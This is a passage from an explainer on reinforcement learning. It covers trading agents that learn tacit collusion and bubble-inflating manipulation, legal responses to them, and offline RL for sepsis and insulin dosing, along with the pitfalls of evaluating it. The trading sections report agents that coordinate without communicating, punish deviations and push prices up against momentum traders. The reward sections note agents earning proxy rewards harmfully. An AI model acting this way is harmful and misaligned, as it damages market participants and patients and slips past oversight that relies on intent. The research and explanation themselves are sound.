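When there was little noise, the agents kept their orders small because a large order set off retaliation. In the example, agent A gains $2 by buying 4 units while B buys 3. If both then buy 4 for the next two periods, A earns $16 instead of $18 each time. That costs A 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.95² = $3.71 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, which is more than the $2 it gained.

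B cannot see A's order, but it can see that the price rose by $7 instead of $6. Economists call it a price trigger when a price move beyond some threshold starts a period of aggressive trading. To look for one, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order after training had finished. When the order was 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react on average. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount for all three sizes, and the reaction was much weaker a period later. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, Δ fell to zero.

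Agents can learn this behavior without understanding deterrence. Early in training they act mostly at random, and large orders are profitable against random opponents. As exploration fades, all the agents place large orders, profits shrink, and the Q-values of large orders fall. Small orders eventually have the highest Q-value in states where the last price moved only moderately. Small orders lead to another moderate price, so the agents keep placing them. After a strong price move, large orders still have the highest Q-value, so the agents place those instead, which acts as the punishment.

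### When bad luck has the same effect

Heavy noise trading makes a price trigger useless, because an agent can no longer infer anything about the other agent's order from a $7 rise. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because of a learning error.

Suppose that noise traders in the example now buy or sell 30 units with equal probability, moving the price by $30, and that agent B buys 3. If A buys 4, it either loses $100 or makes $140, an average gain of $20. If it buys 3, it loses $72 or makes $108, an average gain of $18. So the larger order is better, and A's Q-values start at the correct 20 and 18. Leaving out future rewards, with a learning rate of 0.1, one unlucky large order changes its Q-value to

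20 + 0.1 × (−100 − 20) = 8

and A switches to the smaller order. A lucky draw would have raised the Q-value to 32, but then A would have kept buying 4, and later results would have pulled the estimate back towards 20. After the unlucky draw there is no such correction, because A now buys 4 only when it explores. The same bad luck with the smaller order lowers its Q-value from 18 to 9, which is still above 8. A second unlucky draw in a row would send A back to the larger order. But large orders have larger swings, so over many periods they are more likely to end up badly undervalued.

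If both agents make this mistake, each buys 3 and earns $18 on average instead of $16. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". When they forced one agent to place a larger order in the noisy market, it earned more that period, and the other agent did not retaliate. The first agent still returned to its smaller order.

Accounts differ on whether agents collude at middle noise levels. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, writes that collusion appears when noise is low and when it is high, "but not in the middle". The 2025 paper reports that average profits were lowest at middle noise levels but stayed above the competitive benchmark throughout, so agents there still colluded, though weakly.

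Whether the learning error counts as collusion is also disputed. Dou and colleagues concede that it might not under a common definition, which requires agents to punish deviations, but they include it because it harms the market in much the same way. Restricting an agent's memory is the obvious remedy because it could disable price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the learning error worse.

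### Agents that plan

The agents described so far trade too cautiously, so the price moves less than it should. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up also written with Goldstein and Ji, the agents push the price too far. The paper gives them a planning module that predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's market, and it adds momentum traders, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen.

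Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $102. The planning agents buy heavily and push the price to $103. Momentum traders see the rise and buy too, which takes it to $105. The agents then sell to them, and the price falls back to $102, leaving the momentum traders with a loss. The prices here are illustrative, but the agents followed this sequence in the simulations. They can also do the reverse after bad news, driving the price too low.

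Such a scheme is harder to sustain than an ordinary cartel. Once the price is at $105, every agent would do better by selling before the others, which would end the bubble early. Punishment is also weak if no large bubble forms, because there is little profit for the others to take away. According to Dou, when momentum trading was strong, the agents overcame both problems by combining price triggers, without communicating.

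Goldstein suggests that regulators may worry more about this behaviour than about collusion, because it makes prices more volatile and crashes more likely. It also involves a more capable agent, which depends on momentum traders continuing to follow.

### Do other experiments agree?

Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo of the business school HEC Paris studied market makers that use Q-learning. Market makers post prices at which they will buy and sell, and they earn the difference, called the spread. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Dou and colleagues describe the behavior of the HEC agents as another case of algorithmic collusion, in which market makers use their market power to protect themselves from better-informed traders. The HEC agents are stateless, meaning they don't base their choices on past prices, so they cannot punish a rival for undercutting them. A high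 spread between such agents therefore has to come from the way they learn.

Order execution is closer to what banks are known to use RL for. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026), two agents each sell 100 shares of the same stock in ten steps, and every sale lowers the price for both. The pair does best if both sell ten shares per step. But if one agent does this, the other can save money by selling earlier, before its rival's sales have lowered the price. When both sell early, they reach the Nash equilibrium, where each has higher costs than if both had sold evenly.

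Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs of agents at each of three noise levels. With almost no noise, most pairs had costs between the competitive and cooperative levels. At the two higher noise levels, only about half did. In many of the other pairs, one agent sold faster and saved money at the other's expense. Low costs alone don't show that the agents would punish a deviation, and Lillo and Macrì say only that the results might be compatible with tacit collusion.

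Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tested directly for punishment. Their agents could use past prices and their own trades since the start of the order. In all ten trained pairs, both agents had lower costs than at the Nash equilibrium, though higher than with full cooperation. The researchers then trained a new agent against the pairs' average selling schedule and found that the new agent could save money by departing from that schedule.

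Next they forced one agent in each original pair to copy the new agent's first trade. The other agent responded by selling faster over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the first still had shares to sell. In every pair, this retaliation cost the deviating agent more than it had gained, whichever agent deviated. The agent that retaliated did about as well as if it had not. This is much stronger evidence of collusion than low costs, but the test covered only one kind of deviation by one of two agents, with almost no random price movement. Dou and colleagues found that price triggers break down as noise increases, so a test in a noisier market could turn out differently.

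The main contrary result comes from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025). Wang and colleagues paired two market-making agents that each pursued their own profit. The agents' quotes differed, one agent took 63% of the trades and earned more than the other, and the researchers found "no evidence of collusion". They suggest this is probably because a random process outside the agents' control set the asset's price.

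The experiment's design allows other explanations. One agent trained first, and the other then trained against its fixed policy. Neither could see the other's quotes, and the asset price they could see did not respond to anyone's trades, so neither could detect undercutting, let alone punish it. When Wang and colleagues paired two copies of the same agent, the average spread was 4.24, against 4.19 for one copy alone. Fixed policies that cannot observe a rival cannot respond to competition, so the experiment provides little evidence about what agents would do if they learned side by side.

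### Does the laboratory matter?

Goldstein argues that such simulations avoid a weakness of experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than at work. AI agents, in Goldstein's words, "do not know the difference between the two", so concerns about whether the results carry over to the real world (external validity) are unlikely to arise.

A Q-learning agent will behave the same way wherever it runs if it gets the same inputs and rewards. But a real market would give it different ones, and the experiments show how sensitive the outcome is to them. In Dou and colleagues' results, one mechanism replaced another when noise increased, and price triggers disappeared when there were few information-insensitive investors.

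It seems especially important that the simulated agents, when choosing an order, know exactly what the previous period's asset was worth. This lets them judge whether its price moved too much. Dou and colleagues have in mind options and futures, whose value becomes known at expiry. The owner of an ordinary share never finds out its true value, so a trigger based on the gap between price and value would be much harder to learn.

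The learning settings would also be hard to match in live trading. At one decision per second and six and a half hours of trading a day, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. Firms can train in a simulator instead, as Dou and colleagues point out, but a simulator contains the firm's guesses about its rivals, not the rivals' actual agents. In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, and in both execution studies, the agents that cooperated had learned alongside each other. Pairing agents from separate training runs would show whether they still cooperate when they haven't learned together.

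Real opponents also include people, conventional algorithms and new firms. Suppose a newcomer in the example above doesn't learn and always buys 4 units. It earns $20 while the other agent holds back. Retaliation would reduce the newcomer's profit but wouldn't change how much it buys, so the other agent has no reason to keep holding back.

These objections don't show that collusion is unlikely in practice. Real agents may be more capable than a Q-table, and Dou and colleagues found that giving their agents a longer memory strengthened the price triggers. They are more cautious than Goldstein, calling their study a proof of concept and asking for future work to use markets estimated from real data.

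Market data can't yet show whether trading agents learn to collude or manipulate prices. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so they can't check whether prices behave differently where learning agents trade. The AFM found no RL among high-speed traders in 2022, but the group was too small to settle the question.

### Laws that look for an agreement

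Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Investigators therefore look for messages or other signs of a shared plan. Dou and colleagues trace this approach to historical and laboratory research suggesting that people need to communicate to sustain collusion. If so, a lack of communication is a reasonable sign that human traders are competing, but a poor sign that learning agents are, because two firms could deploy such agents independently, for honest reasons, and still earn cartel-like profits.

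If the firms had bought their agents from the same vendor, investigators would at least have contracts to examine, though buying the same software is not in itself an agreement to collude. In the 2023 draft, Dou and colleagues compare a shared learning error to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier.

US and EU laws against market manipulation treat intent differently. The US Securities Exchange Act prohibits certain trades that move a price if the trader makes them "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell, which is hard to apply to a firm whose agent discovered the tactic by itself. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers trading that is likely to send misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, and its basic prohibition does not require proof of intent, so it could apply to agents that inflate a bubble. It is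 much harder to apply to agents that merely place smaller orders than competing traders would, because speculators have no general duty to trade aggressively.

Regulators could judge results instead, but they would need to know what profits competition would have produced. Dou and colleagues can calculate that figure only because they designed the market. Regulators could also test the agents' behaviour by forcing a deviation, as Koulouris and Campajola did, but they would need both firms' agents in one simulator. The test would also miss collusion caused by a learning error, where no agent retaliates.

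It may also be possible to train agents not to retaliate. Koulouris and Campajola describe CURB, a method by Sivachandran and Paleja that penalises an agent for changing its behaviour in response to past events and adds artificial examples of deviations that go unpunished. In simulated competition over prices and quantities, it reduced both collusion and retaliation. It would be harder to use in trading, because a good execution agent legitimately needs to react to recent prices.

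Supervisors have been following this research. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues thank audiences at the US Federal Reserve Board, at FINRA, which oversees American brokers, and at a meeting of heads of financial stability at the Bank for International Settlements. The European Central Bank published Goldstein's paper, along with Goldstein's slides for its 2026 forum on central banking. In both, Goldstein questions whether rules built around communication and intent still suit markets where algorithms trade.

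European supervisors are better placed than academics to look for evidence of collusion, because Delegated Regulation 2017/590 requires firms' transaction reports to identify any algorithm that made or carried out an investment decision. The identifier doesn't show whether the algorithm learns, so a supervisor would have to ask the firms which ones do. It could then check whether the learning algorithms trade less on news than others do, and whether they become more aggressive after an unusually large price move.

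## How can a dosing policy be learned and judged from old patient records?

Simulated patients are a poor substitute for sick people. Luo's Oxford thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), tested RL methods for controlling blood sugar in a simulator. A standard Q-learning agent scored +119 on average in the original simulator and −145 in a version where patients' responses to drugs varied more realistically. Most researchers therefore use offline RL on the records of real patients.

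Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which an infection causes life-threatening organ failure. When a patient's blood pressure falls, clinicians give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs short of blood. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) notes that excess fluid can build up in the tissues and damage organs. Clinicians have to revisit the doses for days, and they disagree about which doses are best.

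### From records to doses

The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to the intensive care units of one American teaching hospital and used 80% of them for training.

The researchers took up to 72 hours of data per patient from around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps, so a full record contains 18 decisions. Each step had 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps, and each group became a state. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no rewards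 at intermediate steps.

The agent could then work out what usually followed each dose. Suppose 100 patients in one state received a little fluid and a moderate vasopressor dose. If 70 of them moved to a state worth 80 points and 30 to a state worth 20, that choice is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, leaving out discounting. The agent picks the dose combination with the highest value. Better choices in later states raise the values of those states, so the agent repeats the calculation until its choices stop changing. This method is called policy iteration.

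Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions with different groupings and kept the one whose value had the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the AI Clinician's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses went further above or below them.

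Both results are inferred from what happened to the study's patients, whose clinicians chose every dose without recommendations from the AI Clinician.

### Ten patients out of 10,000

The value of 84.5 comes from importance weighting, a form of off-policy evaluation. It looks for patients who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy would have chosen, and counts each of them more heavily to make up for those who didn't. A patient's weight is

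w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action in that state, and b is the probability that clinicians would. If the new policy always chooses one dose and clinicians choose it half the time, each match multiplies the weight by 1 / 0.5 = 2, and a single mismatch makes the weight zero.

The table shows what this does to a set of 10,000 patients.

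| Decisions per patient | Patients who match throughout | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 5 | about 313 | 32 |
| 10 | about 10 | 1,024 |
| 18 | 0.04 (probably none) | 262,144 |

With ten decisions, the estimate for 10,000 patients rests on about ten people. Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights:

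V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

G is each patient's return. If eight of the ten matching patients survived, V is 60, again leaving out discounting. One death more or fewer would change V by 20 points, while the AI Clinician's lead over the clinicians was 27.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for a survival rate based on eight survivors out of ten runs from 44% to 97%. If all 10,000 patients had followed the policy and 80% had survived, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point.

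The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 10, or 0.1% of the patients. Evaluators can soften the new policy by giving every dose a small probability, so that one mismatch doesn't exclude a patient. But the estimate is then for a slightly different policy, and a few patients may still have most of the total weight.

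Confidence intervals can hide the problem. Researchers often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many samples from the same patients and repeating the estimate on each. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), for example, drew 10,000 samples from 6,928 patients. Drawing more samples doesn't add new patients. If all ten matching patients had survived, every sample that included any of them would show 100% survival, and the interval would have no width, even though the true survival rate could be as low as 69%.

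The weights also depend on b, which researchers have to estimate from the records. If clinicians choose a dose 10% of the time but the model of their behaviour estimates 2%, the weight is five times too large, and two such errors make it 25 times too large. Luo found that the model tended to be least accurate for rare choices, which produce the largest weights.

### Random doses that outscored the doctors

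Luo tested these methods with five policies that no hospital would use. One chose doses at random, one gave no drugs and one always gave the maximum. Another gave either no drugs or the maximum, at random, and the fifth picked each dose as often as clinicians did but ignored the patient's condition. Luo ran 17,550 evaluations of these policies, four RL methods and a model that imitated clinicians, using sepsis records and covering three rewards, nine measures and 13 patient groups.

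With the same ±100 reward as the AI Clinician, weighted importance sampling scored the clinicians at 61.5, random dosing at 86.0 and no drugs at all at 84.29. Random dosing led the clinicians by 24.5 points, almost as large a lead as the AI Clinician's. Luo's result shows that the method can give an obviously bad policy a lead of that size. It doesn't show that Komorowski and colleagues' estimate was wrong, because they had also compared their system with random and no-drug policies, on data from the hospital where they developed it.

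Luo's discount factor was 0.99, so a patient who survives after 18 decisions has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.29. The no-drug policy and the policy that chose between nothing and the maximum both scored exactly 84.29, so one such patient, or a few with records of the same length, probably received nearly all the weight in both estimates.

Switching to a doubly robust estimator did not solve the problem. This estimator combines importance weights with a model of future rewards, and in theory only one of the two needs to be accurate. It scored random dosing at −0.6, whereas importance weighting had scored it at 86.0. Luo concluded that both the weights and the model were inaccurate.

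The best RL method also changed with the reward. One method had the most wins when the reward tracked vital signs, and another when it tracked survival. When the reward tracked organ failure, the model that imitated clinicians had more wins than any RL method. In some patient groups, RL beat imitation on most measures, so Luo sees promise in looking for patients whom RL might help.

### Why patients whose care matched did better

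The AI Clinician's second result, that mortality was lower among patients whose doses matched its recommendations, doesn't require importance weights. But this comparison is vulnerable to confounding, in which something affects both the treatment and the outcome.

Suppose a drug has no effect, and a policy recommends a low dose for everyone. Of 1,000 mildly ill patients, 800 get the low dose, and 10% die whatever the dose. Of 1,000 severely ill patients, 200 get the low dose, and 50% die whatever the dose. Among the 1,000 patients whose dose matched the policy, 80 + 100 = 180 die, or 18%. Among the other 1,000, 20 + 400 = 420 die, or 42%, so the policy appears to more than halve mortality even though the drug has no effect.

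Something similar probably affected the AI Clinician's result. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and the policy recommended them 30% of the time, so both doses were zero at least 53% of the time. The given and recommended doses were close 58% of the time, so at least nine-tenths of those matches were cases where both were zero. Patients who need no vasopressor are usually less ill. Large gaps between the two doses are also more likely in patients on large doses, who tend to be the sickest.

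Researchers can adjust for severity if the records capture it, but some reasons for treatment decisions are never recorded. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes an especially dangerous example. When a patient moves to comfort care, clinicians may stop vasopressors because further treatment would only prolong dying. If the records leave out that decision, they show only a very sick patient whose vasopressors were stopped, and an agent may learn to withdraw treatment from other patients who look the same. A test that scores the agent on how closely it copies clinicians' doses would reward this mistake. The study instead audits policies with counterfactual cases and reports that changing how the agent learns can suppress the error.

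Treatments can be missing from the records too. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared simple fluid policies on sepsis records using a measure of organ failure on which lower is better. A standard method estimated 66.3 for always giving fluids and 67.2 for never giving them, with widely overlapping intervals. When the method allowed for unrecorded treatments, the estimates were 62.1 and 68.6, and the intervals no longer overlapped. Whether the data clearly favoured always giving fluids therefore depended on an assumption about what the records left out.

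Estimates for rarely given doses are also unreliable. Suppose a dose has a true survival rate of 80%, but only three patients in a state received it. There is a 51% chance that all three survived, which would make the dose look perfect. An agent that picks the highest of 25 estimates will often pick one that is high by luck. Some RL methods therefore lower the Q-values of actions that are rare in the data, or forbid those actions. This reduces the risk but also keeps the policy closer to what clinicians already do.

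### Criticism and reply

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments the system suggested for individual patients. The main evidence for the system was a good average result, which can hide dangerous advice in particular cases. They also argued that research on machine learning in healthcare was growing "with relatively little oversight".

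Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They gave more details of the method, partly because it combined intensive care and machine learning, and people in each field knew little about the other's work. They maintained that it had shown how RL could make useful recommendations from intensive care data.

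Their original paper had already acknowledged that the AI Clinician sometimes used laboratory results that clinicians would not yet have had when they chose a dose, and that the test hospitals recorded only deaths in hospital, not deaths within 90 days. It called for trials with real-time data, so it did not present the estimates as enough to justify routine use.

The four-hour steps are another weakness. If a patient's blood pressure drops at one o'clock and a nurse raises the vasopressor dose at two, both events can fall into the same step, and the data may not show which came first. Clinicians also make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to test policies trained on fixed steps, and found that they adapted poorly to irregular timing. Evaluation on old records divided into the same steps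 could not detect this fault.

### When to start vasopressin

In a newer study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide each hour only whether to start vasopressin. In septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, clinicians usually give norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and may add vasopressin as a second. The agent had two actions instead of 25 and didn't choose a dose or decide when to stop.

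The researchers trained the agent on records from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The agent differed from clinicians more in how many patients would get vasopressin than in how early they would get it. In the outside hospitals, clinicians had given the drug to 31% of patients, and the agent would have given it to 87%. Its median starting time was four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for clinicians, and it would have started at a lower norepinephrine dose (0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute).

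Patients whose care agreed with the agent's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply) exceeded a fixed level, were associated with worse survival than clinicians' choices. Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two tests that should show no effect if the analysis is sound. In one, they checked whether agreement predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. Neither test showed a significant effect, which is some evidence against a large bias.

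The result depended on choices that have no obviously right answer. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted every part of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 hours to 20. In the California patients held out for testing, the estimated gain in reward was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129.

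Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46. The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the whole association, so a factor that made both agreement with the agent and death about 46% more likely would be enough. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon surgery or drugs brought it under control, and either could plausibly have an effect that large.

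The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive care clinicians, adds that the learning method could choose, without penalty, actions that clinicians had never taken in a given state. It also objects that importance weighting underuses the difficult cases, where the agent and the clinicians are most likely to differ. In theory the weights correct for this, because a match counts for more when clinicians seldom make that choice, but they can't correct for it if the records contain no case where a clinician made that choice.

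Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths, but they did not test timing, so better timing could still help. The reviewers favour a trial in which a person checks an RL agent's decisions, though perhaps with an agent trained by newer methods.

### A gain that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a stroke study, shows how a result can pass the usual statistical checks and still be wrong. It applied offline RL to the choice of drugs that prevent blood clots, using a registry of 129,000 patients. Importance weighting was unusable because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the data. The study relied mainly on fitted Q evaluation, which learns the new policy's Q-values from the records instead of looking for patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout.

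The first estimate showed a small improvement over clinicians that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward made the estimated improvement larger and lowered the p-value to 0.0002, with an E-value of 18.4. An E-value that high is usually taken to mean that only an extremely strong hidden cause could explain the result. Yet when the researchers compared five families of algorithms on a common reward, they found no evidence that any of them improved on clinicians, and they attribute the apparent gain to confounding. A high E-value is therefore weak reassurance if the result depends on how the researchers defined the reward.

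The study also tested the common shortcut of reporting the Q-values that the agent learned in training. Across about 450 runs, these estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so it tends to select overestimated actions, and the same errors then inflate its reported performance.

### What should count as a good result?

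Survival matters most to patients and doctors, but it is a difficult reward to learn from. In the AI Clinician's data, up to 18 decisions share one result that comes as much as three months later. If a patient receives excellent doses but dies of a second infection, all of those decisions still count as leading to a reward of −100. Luo points out that other illnesses and surgery also affect survival, while the agent controls only fluids and vasopressors. The reward is also the same for a patient who goes home well and one who leaves dependent on a ventilator.

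Intermediate rewards give faster feedback, but an agent can earn them in harmful ways. Vasopressors can raise blood pressure while reducing blood flow to the fingers or the gut. A reward based on average blood sugar would treat a steady 110 milligrams per decilitre the same as equal time at 180 and at a dangerously low 40.

A reward that combines several measures must weight them, and the effects of the weights are easy to miss. One common sepsis reward, as Luo gives it, subtracts 0.125 points when the SOFA score, a 24-point scale of organ failure, rises by one. It subtracts 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 points when lactate rises by one millimole per litre, about as much as for a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale.

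The vasopressin agent gained one point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 if the patient died. It also gained smaller bonuses when blood pressure, lactate and other measures improved. The Bottom Line notes that, leaving out the bonuses, the agent gets the same score for a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours (24 points) as for one who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24).

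Another reward in Luo's tests can score a death higher than a survival. It subtracts a risk score between 0 and 1 at every step, and another point if the patient dies. Without discounting, a patient who survives 18 steps at a risk of 0.3 scores −5.4. One who spends four steps at 0.8 and then dies scores −3.2 − 1 = −4.2, which is higher because the penalties stop at death.

The choice of reward can decide whether a policy appears to save lives. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares seven policies trained with different rewards. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2% across the policies and was 14.5% for the clinicians.

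Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to learn the reward from doctors' accounts. A language model read each stay's discharge summary and scored it from 1 (a sudden and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). On a sample of 150 summaries, the model's scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another.

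The researchers then trained a network to give each step a reward, so that the total was higher for the patient with the better score. If two patients' totals are R₁ and R₂, the model puts the probability that the first had the better course at

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

For example, if two patients' rewards total 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the first ranks higher is 73%. If the second ranked higher based on the summaries, training would adjust the rewards to lower that probability. Comparisons counted for more when the scores were further apart and when the summaries contained more information about sepsis treatment. The resulting reward covers aspects of recovery beyond survival, and nobody has to choose a weight for each laboratory value.

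Tan and colleagues used the reward to train a policy on 80% of 25,370 intensive care stays and kept the rest for testing. They measured whether patients did worse when their care departed further from the policy, because policies trained on different rewards could not be fairly compared by estimated reward. The association with deaths was about as strong as for policies trained on survival, and the associations with days without organ support and time to recover from shock were stronger. The pattern was similar in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

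This test has the same weakness as the comparison of matching patients used for the AI Clinician, and Tan and colleagues say that it doesn't establish cause. It also favours policies that recommend light treatment, as theirs often did. A patient who needed few vasopressors would have received treatment close to what such a policy recommends, and would also have more days without organ support, because the study's definition of those days includes being off vasopressors. The language model read each summary after the outcome was known, so the reward may partly reflect how ill the patient was rather than how well the doses worked.

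## What happened when dosing systems reached patients?

In 2022, doctors at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai treated 16 people with type 2 diabetes using insulin doses recommended by an RL system called RL-DITR. The patients' blood sugar fell and none had a severe reaction. But the trial had no control group, so it could not show whether the software did better than doctors alone.

### How RL-DITR chooses a dose

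*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built from the records of 12,981 inpatients. It has a patient model, which predicts how a person's blood sugar will respond to insulin, and a policy, which chooses the doses. The policy is trained on the patient model, so it can try doses that no real patient received. The policy divides each day into seven steps, from before breakfast to bedtime, and plans a whole day's doses at once.

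Training rewarded the policy for good blood sugar levels and penalized it for departing from the doses that doctors had given. The penalty keeps the policy's doses within the range that doctors use, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on their dosing.

The reward runs from −1 to 1 and comes from the Magni risk function, a standard formula for the danger of a blood sugar reading. In the reward's usual form, a reading of about 112 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) scores 1, 180 scores about 0, and anything above about 219 scores −1. Wang and colleagues also gave −1 to every reading below 70. A reading of 40, which can cause a seizure, therefore gets the same reward as one of 65 or 220. Any extra caution about severe lows has to come from the doctors, whose doses the policy imitates and who review its advice.

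The patient model's blood sugar predictions were wrong by about 40 mg/dL on average. If it predicts 100 mg/dL and the true value is 60, the patient has low blood sugar.

Before the trial, the system and 15 doctors recommended doses for the same 40 past patients. Three senior endocrinologists, who did not know which plans came from the software, set the reference doses. The system's doses differed from theirs by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for the most senior group. The comparison measured agreement with experts, not the effect on patients. The three experts also worked at Zhongshan, one of the two hospitals whose records trained the system, so a policy that had partly learned to imitate doctors there may have had an advantage.

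### The trial in 16 patients

Each patient followed the system's recommendations for up to five days. The system was advisory: a doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. The doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood sugar (finger-prick tests) | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 61.4% | 85.5% |
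| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

In questionnaires, doctors gave the system 4.14 out of 5 overall. They rated it higher for saving time (4.50) than for being effective (4.00).

Blood sugar would probably have fallen without the software, perhaps by as much. The patients had been admitted to hospital because their diabetes was poorly controlled, and while there they ate standard meals and doctors adjusted their insulin every day. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues used published work and the hospital's earlier patients to estimate what doctors would achieve on their own. They assumed that average blood sugar would fall by about 45 mg/dL from a starting level of about 198. With RL-DITR, it fell by 45 from 200.

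The trial's small size also limits the safety result. No severe events occurred in 16 patients, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 21%. The trial does show that the software could run inside a working hospital's record system and that doctors would use most of its doses.

### A randomised trial of a different tool

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of insulin software, also run at Zhongshan, with two other Shanghai hospitals. Some of the researchers had worked on RL-DITR too, but Ying and colleagues describe this tool only as AI-based, never mention RL and cite a different paper for its development. The trial is therefore not evidence about RL-DITR, though it shows what a control group adds.

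The researchers randomly assigned 149 inpatients to doses chosen by the software or by senior endocrinologists. Over five days, blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The interval stayed above −6, the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the software "noninferior", but the trial didn't show that the software was better.

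Doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, which is weak evidence about whether they would catch a bad one. Such close agreement would also make it harder for a system to keep learning from its own patients, because their records would contain only eight decisions in which a doctor rejected its advice.

Other trials of "AI" insulin advice are just as hard to count as evidence for RL. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* lists a six-month trial in 108 people aged 10 to 21. The software did no worse than doctors at adjusting doses, but its developers had not fully disclosed the algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, cautions that "AI-assisted" covers several quite different kinds of software.

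### Insulin after heart surgery

GLUCOSE, an RL system from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, recommends insulin doses for patients in intensive care after heart surgery. Its method is "distributional", meaning it learns the range of results a dose might have as well as the average. Two doses can have the same average result, and so the same ordinary Q-value, even if one carries a small risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

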